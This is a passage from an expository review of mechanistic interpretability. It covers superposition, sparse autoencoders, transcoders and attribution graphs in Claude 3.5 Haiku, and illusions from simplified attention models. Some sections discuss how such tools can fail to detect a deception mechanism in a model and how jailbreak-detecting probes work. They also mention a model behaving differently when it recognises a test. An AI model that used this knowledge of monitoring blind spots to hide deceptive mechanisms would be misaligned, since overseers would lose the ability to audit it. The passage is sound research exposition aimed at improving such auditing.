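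Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) make the most direct comparison with language models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They kept the toy model's architecture but made some features more common than others, then studied how the loss falls as the number of hidden dimensions, m, grows. If the model stores only the most common features, how fast the loss falls depends on how common the rest are. When the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly like 1/m^(α−1). If the model stores all features in superposition, the loss comes mostly from squared overlaps between directions, and it falls like 1/m over a wide range of frequencies.

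These predictions differ widely for language. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so without much superposition, widening a network should hardly reduce its loss. In four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the part of the loss that depends on size falls as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. This is much closer to the prediction for strong superposition.

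They also treated every token as a feature and measured the overlaps between the tokens' directions in the matrix that produces the output. The mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m, as the toy model predicts. This second result is less informative, because with 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions, the mean squared overlap can't be below about 0.00098, and random directions would have 0.001. The measurement shows that the directions are well spread out, which wasn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that training arranged them in any special way.

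Tokens are also an unusually safe choice of feature, because we already know that there are more of them than dimensions. Engineers fix the vocabulary in advance, and the network has to score every token in it. The superposition hypothesis is more interesting for features that nobody has listed, such as honesty or sarcasm, which the measurement doesn't cover.

Liu and colleagues' result makes superposition a more plausible cause of the loss curve, but other causes could produce the same curve. They mention another toy model, in which many parameters do the same job with independent noise, that also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, though they think it applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. Their own model leaves out the transformer layers, so to explain the measured exponent they have to assume that the loss from those layers falls at a similar rate.

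### Days of the week

The toy model assumes that every feature is a single direction, which can only be more or less active. There is now good evidence against the general form of this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and do the same for the months. A circle takes two dimensions, which can't be treated as two separate features because the position along one nearly determines the position along the other. The researchers also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for sums such as adding two days to Monday. They therefore revised the superposition hypothesis to allow a single feature to have several dimensions.

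They also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because phrases such as "early morning" move a day's activations slightly towards the day before. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found little support for it. Naming a time of day turned the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size to naming a time. Moving the activations up to halfway to the next day changed the hour the network predicted for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

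Gupta and colleagues also moved the activations steadily around the circle at an early layer. The network's output barely changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. Sentences that were ambiguous between two days didn't produce activations in these gaps either. Their activations mostly moved towards the centre while staying in line with one of the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the network has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

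This brings weekdays somewhat closer to the original picture, since we could describe seven separate states as seven one-dimensional features that never occur together. But the days are still in calendar order, and the directions of neighbouring days, measured from the centre, overlap by about 0.6 even though the network has thousands of dimensions available. The toy model with independent features doesn't explain the order or the overlap, but correlations in the text might explain both.

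What the network does with the circle also matters. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, who found that a network may represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculation. They also tested only one circle, for a concept that is discrete anyway. Results may differ for colours or numbers, and other researchers have reported that numbers lie along a helix.

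### From hypothesis to premise

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues presented superposition and linear features as hypotheses and argued for them. They said that most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, so a later layer can easily read a feature that lies along a direction. In 2025, Liu and colleagues included among their "empirical principles" the claim that language models represent more things than they have dimensions. This is true of tokens by design, but they state the claim generally.

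Most researchers make more careful claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still lists both ideas under "core hypotheses" and cites recent calls for falsifiable claims. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, claims only that the toy models proved superposition "in at least some situations".

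The assumptions have had more influence through the choice of methods. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the toy models prompted the effort to decode superposition in real language models, mostly with sparse autoencoders, which look for a large set of directions that are rarely active. A researcher who uses one in effect assumes that the network's features are sparse directions, even if she calls this a hypothesis.

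The toy model has also influenced which questions researchers ask. When it stores two features in opposite directions, the matrix WᵀW contains a −1 that connects the first feature to the second one's output. This connection does nothing useful and exists only because the features share a dimension. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections a central obstacle to understanding a whole network from its weights. They say they turned to explaining a network's behavior on one input at a time mainly to avoid these connections.

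*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that curved features limit where the theory's assumptions hold, but don't contradict anything proved under those assumptions. This is correct, since no experiment on Llama could change p²/3. But this defence treats the assumptions as domain assumptions, which restrict where the theory applies, just as the formula for falling in a vacuum applies only where air resistance is negligible. It leaves open which parts of a language model the theory covers.

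Another defence makes the hypothesis hard to test at all. Elhage and colleagues remark that we can describe even a nonlinear code as a linear one with more exotic features. They give an example of such a code, which packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, t is 0.362. The first decimal place holds a rounded version of x, and the remaining digits hold y. They found that even a rough version of this code, which a network could compute, beats storing one number or the average when both numbers are always active. They doubt that large networks use such codes much, because these are probably hard to learn and cost many neurons to pack and unpack. They call part of this argument intuition, and they list the question as open.

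The answer matters for safety because Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a network's features would help rule out harmful behaviour such as deliberate deception. Someone who examined t as a direction would find that it matches x to within 0.1 on every input. She could reasonably label it "the x feature", and y would be missing from her list.

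## Replacing parts of a language model with sparse features

If a language model stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions before they can read the features. They can record the model's activations and assume that only a few features are active at once. They usually apply this assumption by training a second network to rewrite the activations as a short list of active features.

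### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has an encoder and a decoder. Let x be the activations at one point in the language model while it processes one token. The encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature activations,

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training minimises

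‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. Engineers have to control the length of the columns, or training could lower the penalty just by making the activations tiny and the columns long. Researchers label the features only after training, mostly by reading the texts on which each one is most active.

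Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, then x = (0.8, 0). An encoder that uses the same three directions computes 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, and the ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. The decoder then correctly returns (0.8, 0). But if the first two features are both active with strength 0.8, then x = (0.4, 0.69), the encoder gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and the decoder returns only half of x. A good SAE therefore depends on the features being sparse.

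The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature it finds. For example, if one feature is active with strength 0.8, the estimate a that minimises (0.8 − a)² + λa is 0.8 − λ/2. Newer versions reduce this problem with a penalty that levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it roughly counts the active features.

Penalising the number of active features causes a different problem. A text about New York should activate both a "U.S. city" feature and a "New York" feature, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "New York" direction includes whatever U.S. cities have in common, one active feature is enough and the penalty is only λ. Training therefore favours a "U.S. city" feature that is inactive for New York. Researchers call this feature absorption. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles" as an example of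 the kind of feature it produces.

### From describing a layer to imitating it

An SAE gives back the activations it received, so it describes what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. A language model of the usual type alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and tries to predict its output y:

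ŷ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

A transcoder is trained to minimize ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where y is the MLP's output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of it. This loss is almost the same as an SAE's, but the transcoder is an alternative to the MLP, with more neurons and fewer of them active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders trained on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

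In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) says he underestimated how radical the change from SAEs to transcoders was. An SAE that reconstructs the activations well from understandable features is a valid description of what they contain, even if the network uses a different description. But a transcoder can have understandable features and a small error and still be wrong about how the layer works.

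### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research network, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They replaced every MLP with the transcoder's predictions, kept the original attention layers, and called the result a replacement model.

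The largest replacement for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the network was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement is presumably higher on easier text. Still, a replacement that chooses a different token half the time can't explain much on its own. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, so the transcoder then receives activations unlike those in its training data.

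They therefore make a separate, corrected version for each prompt. At each MLP they compute the error e = y − ŷ and add it back, so that the output is

ŷ + e = y

The corrected version, called the local replacement model, also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the scaling factors that normalise the activations. It gives exactly the same output as the network on that prompt. This match is no evidence for the features, because the error terms would produce it even if the transcoder predicted zero everywhere.

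With everything frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. If an earlier feature has activation 2 and the weight from it to a later feature is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens through the features to the output. Error terms also appear as nodes, but they have no inputs because nobody can explain where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues then remove unimportant nodes, which usually makes the graph about ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

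A better measure of a graph is the share of the influence on the output that it traces back to the prompt. In one example, this share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. The rest of the influence came from error terms.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the network correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The network might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

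Researchers grouped related features by hand and labeled each group. In the resulting graph, the "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, which combines with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this two-step route.

They fixed the labels and groups before testing the graph on the original network. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the network named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the network completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

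In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the network answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the state features shouldn't have produced California's capital. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the replacement wasn't a U.S. state.

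In these experiments, the researchers hold some activations fixed during an intervention, so some effects on other features must match the graph regardless of what the network does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns, usually change several features together, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. The swap is good evidence that the network can use something about the state as an intermediate step, but weaker evidence that each feature in the graph does exactly what its label describes.

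Arithmetic gives a stricter test, because we know what the answer should be after a change. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using some features that track the last digit and others that track the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the network had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the network answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers. The separate paths are probably real, but the graph didn't predict exactly how they combine.

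### How close the mechanisms are

Ameisen and colleagues also measured agreement more systematically:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same next token as the 18-layer network, without error terms | 50% of selected prompts |
| Normalised error in predicting MLP outputs, 18-layer network | about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token |
| The same for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7%, with 235 features active per token |
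| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it from the network | 0.72 |
| Effect of a change, one layer later, in the local replacement model and the network | cosine similarity about 0.8, normalised squared error about 0.4 |

The last row compares mechanisms most directly. A cosine similarity of 0.8 means the two effects point in directions about 37 degrees apart. If they are equally large, the squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared size of the effect, which matches the reported figure. After one layer, the local replacement model predicts the effect of a change only roughly, and the discrepancies grow considerably over the following layers.

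Making the transcoder larger reduced its reconstruction error but didn't make it better at predicting the effects of changes to the network. The predicted directions became slightly worse, and the predicted sizes were badly wrong, especially for larger transcoders. A researcher who judged transcoders only by how well they match the network's activations would still choose the largest one.

### The same output by another route

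Olah's toy model reproduces this problem in a case where we know the true mechanism. The network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On ordinary random inputs, a transcoder learns the same two terms for each number. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, in the training data. When it made up about 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that activated on this input and produced the whole output at once.

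The sparsity penalty explains why. The correct method needs three active features for the repeated input, and the memorised answer needs only one. A simplified version of such a feature is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

which writes its value into each of the first three outputs. At (1, 1, 1) its value is 1 and all three outputs are correct. Now lower x₁ to 0.9. The network's outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. If the usual features stay inactive, the transcoder's become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because changing the first number affects the other two. At (1, 0, 0) the memorised feature is silent and the usual features take over. Someone who checked only the repeated input and widely scattered ones would see nothing wrong.

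Olah suggests training the transcoder to match both the network's output and its Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, the network's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones throughout the first three rows and columns. Penalising this difference removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and he doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real network, because superposition blurs the Jacobian.

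A transcoder has less freedom than this example may suggest, because it has to match the network after every layer. Two sorting programs can produce the same sorted list in different ways, but as Olah points out, they are probably the same program if their memory also matches after every step.

In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to the outputs of several layers. Suppose one layer of a network turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and the next turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful transcoder needs two active features. A cross-layer one can use a single "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" into the first layer's output and "Austin" into the second's. Both outputs are correct and the sparsity penalty is lower, but in the graph "Texas" no longer leads to "Austin". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this kind of error in a small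 logical network with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps and still matched the network's behaviour.

In the Dallas graph, the "Texas" step is fairly credible because it appeared despite the transcoder's bias toward leaving it out, and because it held up in the swap. The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful. It may be a real shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or partly a shortcut in the transcoder.

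Testing a replacement on unfamiliar inputs helps, but it can't show that the replacement uses the same method as the original. In an online discussion of the paper on unfaithful circuits, one of the researchers gave the example of two networks that multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. The difference wouldn't matter to a user who only wants products, but it would matter to someone who plans to edit one network after studying the other.

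### When nobody finds a deception feature

Barez and colleagues call the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers who study a more interpretable stand-in for a network need some way to know that it works like the network. The problem is most serious when they find nothing. If they search a replacement model for features involved in deception and find none, the network may still contain a mechanism for deception. Barez and colleagues say the researchers can conclude only that they didn't find one in the stand-in, which they consider far from a useful guarantee.

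The method can miss a mechanism that is in the error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled letters, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. This failure is awkward because people who want to misuse a language model often write unusual prompts.

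The mechanism may also depend on attention. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, the network predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed "Aunt" before. The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the network attended to it.

A concept like deception may be spread over many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but there wasn't one. If there is no single feature for saying "during", a search for a deception feature could fail even if the transcoder had captured everything relevant.

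Lindsey and colleagues found that in some rhyming couplets, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for a possible rhyme such as "rabbit" before it begins the second line. Changing these features changes how the line ends. They detected such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the network plans only some of its rhymes or the transcoder lacks features for the rest.

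A negative result is still evidence that a mechanism is absent, and its strength depends on how often the method finds mechanisms that are present. Suppose 10 out of 100 networks have a deceptive mechanism, and the method detects 30% of them with no false alarms. It will flag 3 networks and clear 97, of which 7 are deceptive, so a negative result lowers the risk only from 10% to about 7%. If the method detected 90% of them, a negative result would lower the risk to about 1%.

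Researchers can't infer this detection rate from the reconstruction error. They could estimate it by training networks with known hidden behaviours and counting how many they find, though the estimate might not apply to deception that arises in other ways. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers at least state what they examined, for example that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores. They also want researchers to combine the search with behavioural tests and adversarial evaluation.

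Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. That rate is respectable for exploratory research, where one good example can show that a network can plan a rhyme, but the graphs miss too much to show that a network is not deceptive.

### Do the features help with anything?

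People who don't care about mechanisms can ask whether sparse features do practical jobs better than simpler methods. Early results looked promising. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which SAE features helped to remove bias from a classifier, find misaligned features in a network that had learned human preferences, and stop a language model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data were scarce. But each study examined a single example in detail, and some compared SAEs with weaker alternatives than others did.

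In a broader test, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary linear probes trained on raw activations. They expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, such as scarce or wrongly labelled training data. On average, however, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on raw activations in every condition they tested.

SAE probes did win on some individual datasets, and an average can hide a method that is very good at a few tasks. So Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding SAE probes to a toolkit of other methods improved it. Adding them didn't consistently help. SAEs also seemed useful for noticing misleading correlations and badly labelled data, until the researchers found simpler methods that did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that they had really wanted SAEs to win, that they were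 misled at first by promising results, and that the advantage kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on types of jailbreak that hadn't appeared in training. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.) They had hoped that SAE probes, which use a few meaningful features, would be less likely to learn accidental quirks of the training data. But the SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed almost perfectly. Partly because of this, the team reduced its basic research on SAEs.

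These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs to detect a property that someone can already name and label. They are weaker evidence about whether the features are real. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it can't add information. It can only make existing information easier to find, and a linear probe already finds many properties easily. The tests also don't cover cases where nobody knows what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes and discovered the planning by looking at the graph. They couldn't have trained a probe for rhyme planning before they thought of it.

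### Features as tools

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team had earlier named scaling SAEs to larger networks as one of its two main goals. Under the new approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and judge methods by their results on that task. They start with simple methods such as prompting or probing and develop new ones only if those fail.

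This is close to Friedman's position, including his demand for a comparison with rivals. Showing that an SAE feature predicts harmful prompts 90% of the time means very little if a linear probe achieves 99%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet network behaves differently when it recognises a test. In that study, simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, worked better than more complex methods.

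Pragmatic researchers can still use sparse features by accepting them in van Fraassen's sense, without calling them the network's concepts. Someone who accepts the "Texas" feature in this way expects it to be active on new texts about Texas and swapping it for "California" to change the model's answers to other questions about the state. She has no view on whether the network itself is built from such features.

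Joshi and colleagues place van Fraassen among the precursors of pragmatic interpretability, and their account of the evidence fits this reading well. Training an SAE gives a sparse set of directions that reconstruct the training activations with little error. A good label predicts when a feature is active on new text. Removing part of a network shows how its behaviour changes on the tested prompts. None of these results establishes that the features are the only correct set.

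Joshi and colleagues also say that what we can learn about a network depends on what we can do to it. A magnet lets us tell a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, which we can't do by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, a researcher who only records activations should limit her claims to activations. If she can also intervene on the network, her model has more phenomena to fit.

But pragmatic researchers have the same difficulty as Hausman's used-car buyer, because they want their methods to work on cases beyond the test. Smith and colleagues tested linear probes on new jailbreaks for this reason, and the probes passed, but future jailbreaks may be different again. Joshi and colleagues think researchers need causal assumptions to say when success on a stand-in task should carry over to the real problem, so pragmatic researchers can't ignore mechanisms completely.

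Choosing only problems whose value is obvious beforehand is also risky. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical effects of their theories before developing them. Google DeepMind's team allows research driven by curiosity, but recommends limiting its time and testing the result on a practical task at the end.

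### Features as the network's own mechanism

Olah hopes for useful explanations that people can also deeply trust, including on inputs unlike any they have tested. He says that failures of mechanistic faithfulness directly undermine this hope. A transcoder that memorises an answer the network computes, for example, will mislead the researcher. Olah is less worried about complexity. A transcoder that uses many separate features to approximate a circle makes the network harder to understand, but the researcher can still learn true things from it.

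The swap from Texas to California supports the belief that the network represents the state somewhere near the swapped features' directions and uses it to find the capital. An entity realist, who believes in things that she can manipulate, might go further and say that the feature is real because changing it changes the answer. But many directions would pass the same test. Researchers can also make a steering direction by averaging the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. If a direction made this way from prompts about California and Texas also produced "Sacramento", we wouldn't conclude that both it and the transcoder's features were the network's basic units.

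Stronger claims than this require replacement models that better match the network's response to interventions. Ameisen and colleagues say that a faithful graph should predict how changing any feature, at any layer, affects any other feature, but they acknowledge that their graphs predict well only over a few layers. Barez and colleagues suggest training replacement models to match the network's response to interventions as well as its activations. This would make the models more faithful for the interventions used in training, but researchers would still have to test them on others.

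The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter language model takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Barez and colleagues consider the method impractical for the largest networks. Smaller groups can use *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program that builds attribution graphs from existing transcoders and lets users test the graphs by intervention.

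Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey recommends SAEs, circuit discovery and probes for monitoring a language model while it runs. To look for hidden problems before release, it recommends behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing by other language models. It also cites a study that found no clear improvement over behavioural testing alone when auditing systems had access to activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another network's activations.

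## Simplified attention that fails on new inputs

Attribution graphs don't explain attention. Researchers often study it by simplifying the activations that determine it, for instance by keeping only the directions in which those activations vary most. The simplified model can match the network on every familiar input and still fail on new ones.

Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, and outputs the sign of a + 4b. In the available data, a is always 10 or −10, and b is always 0.5 or −0.5, independently of a. The variance of a is 100 and the variance of b is 0.25, so a simplified model that keeps only a retains 100/100.25 = 99.75% of the variance. It also gets every prediction right, because 4b is only 2 or −2 and can't change the sign of the sum. On new inputs, b is 5 or −5. Then 4b is 20 or −20, so the network always outputs the sign of b, and the simplified model is wrong half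 the time.

As with Lucas's inflation line, more data of the old kind wouldn't have revealed the problem. Refitting the simplified model on the new data wouldn't fix it. The variance of b is now 25, but the variance of a is still 100, so a method that keeps the direction with the most variance would choose a again. Variance measures how much an activation changes, which may have little to do with how much the output depends on it. But if the researcher looks inside the network, as Hausman advised, and sees that it multiplies b by 4, she can work out that her model may fail once b is larger than 2.5.

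### Matching brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first posted in 2023), Dan Friedman, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in small trained networks.

They studied transformers, the usual architecture for language models. At each position in a text, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query q at the current position with the key k at each position so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

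weight of position j = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

The head then outputs an average of the values using these weights. If three positions have q·k scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The networks' task was to continue sequences of balanced brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Yao and colleagues had designed a two-layer solution by hand in 2021. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In "( [ ]" the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so from the third position the second layer attends to "(".

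Dan Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 200,000 sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. Each layer had one attention head, with 32 numbers in each key and query. When they plotted the keys and queries in a few dimensions, the networks seemed to have learned something like the hand-made solution.

They then tested the networks on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners. The networks were perfect on familiar structures, meaning patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training with other bracket types. They were nearly perfect on new structures and about 75% accurate on more deeply nested sequences.

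### Too pessimistic and too optimistic

The researchers simplified the attention in the second layer in three ways. The first two use keys and queries collected from 1,000 training sequences. One method projects them onto the first few singular vectors, which are roughly the directions of greatest variation. The other sorts them into clusters and replaces each key or query with the centre of its cluster. The third method, one-hot attention, needs no data. It gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, so weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 1, 0 and 0.

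A simplified model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made nearly all the same predictions as the network on familiar structures. On new structures it often disagreed with the network, which was still almost always right. Clustering had the same problem. A version with eight dimensions also did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the network often succeeded.

Matching brackets always have an even number of symbols between them, and one of the strongest patterns in the keys and queries was whether the depth was odd or even. The errors suggest that the projection kept this pattern but blurred the exact depth, since the simplified models tended to attend to a bracket whose position was wrong by an even number. This rough depth information was enough for the easier sequences.

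The failure on new structures also occurs on ordinary inputs. The sequences with familiar structures had at most 30 symbols and were much shorter than the training sequences, because long structures rarely occur twice. There are 42 ways to arrange five pairs of brackets, but about 9.7 million ways to arrange 15 pairs within a depth of 10. Dan Friedman and colleagues also drew a fresh sample from the same source as the training data. Almost all of its sequences had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long new structures. A researcher could therefore have discovered this failure with an ordinary random sample, but not the failures at greater depths, because the source never produces sequences that deep.

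One-hot attention matched the network closely on new structures but not at greater depths, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. The network sometimes gave the correct bracket the most weight but spread too much weight over other brackets. Suppose the correct bracket has a weight of 0.4 and three brackets of another type have 0.2 each. The other type has 0.6 in total, so the network may choose it, but one-hot attention puts all the weight on the correct bracket.

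An engineer who used the projection to estimate how deeply she could nest brackets before the network failed would underestimate the limit, because the projection removed information that the network used. If she used one-hot attention instead, she would overestimate it, because one-hot attention removed one of the network's faults. Knowing that simplified models are less reliable on new inputs wouldn't be enough to correct either estimate, since the direction of the error depends on what the simplification removes.

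### Computer code

Dan Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on larger networks that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained these networks, which had four layers with four attention heads each, on about 200,000 Java functions. They then simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters the original network had predicted correctly.

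Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a network can often guess from the nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets and largest for words repeated from earlier in the function. After the researchers reduced one head from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. But a researcher who saw 75% agreement on Java would already have been suspicious, so repeated words are a weaker example of a hidden failure than closing brackets are.

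Other kinds of new input caused little or no trouble. Java functions with deeper nesting produced no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code often shows which bracket comes next. In another experiment, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. Simplifying the attention caused no visible gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small one when the sequences were longer than in training.

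Dan Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The data used to fit the simplified model may not contain the relevant variation, in which case more varied data should help. Or the network may represent an important feature only weakly, so the simplification discards it, as b was discarded in the two-number example. They tested only small networks and simplified one component at a time. They think simplifying a whole mechanism at once might produce larger gaps, but they didn't try it.

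### One neuron, several labels

A verbal label for a neuron is an even simpler model, and it can fail in the same way. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, it responded most to historical events with dates. In novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

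Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the lists of neurons' top sentences, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. However, they also saw one in 82% of the lists for randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern didn't show that a neuron was special.

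Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to how the activations are arranged. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will often come from the same small cluster and resemble one another. The annotators' imagination probably contributed too, since some found patterns far more often than others.

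The researchers found some directions with a more general meaning. They checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs. It was true in all four datasets for only 1.9% of the pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

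### Circuits on other inputs

Since 2025, several groups have run such tests on circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network, made up of components and the connections between them, that can do a particular task almost as well as the whole network when the rest is disabled. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure its faithfulness as

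(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the output favours the correct answer over a wrong one. A score of 1 matches the full network, and 0 is no better than having no circuit.

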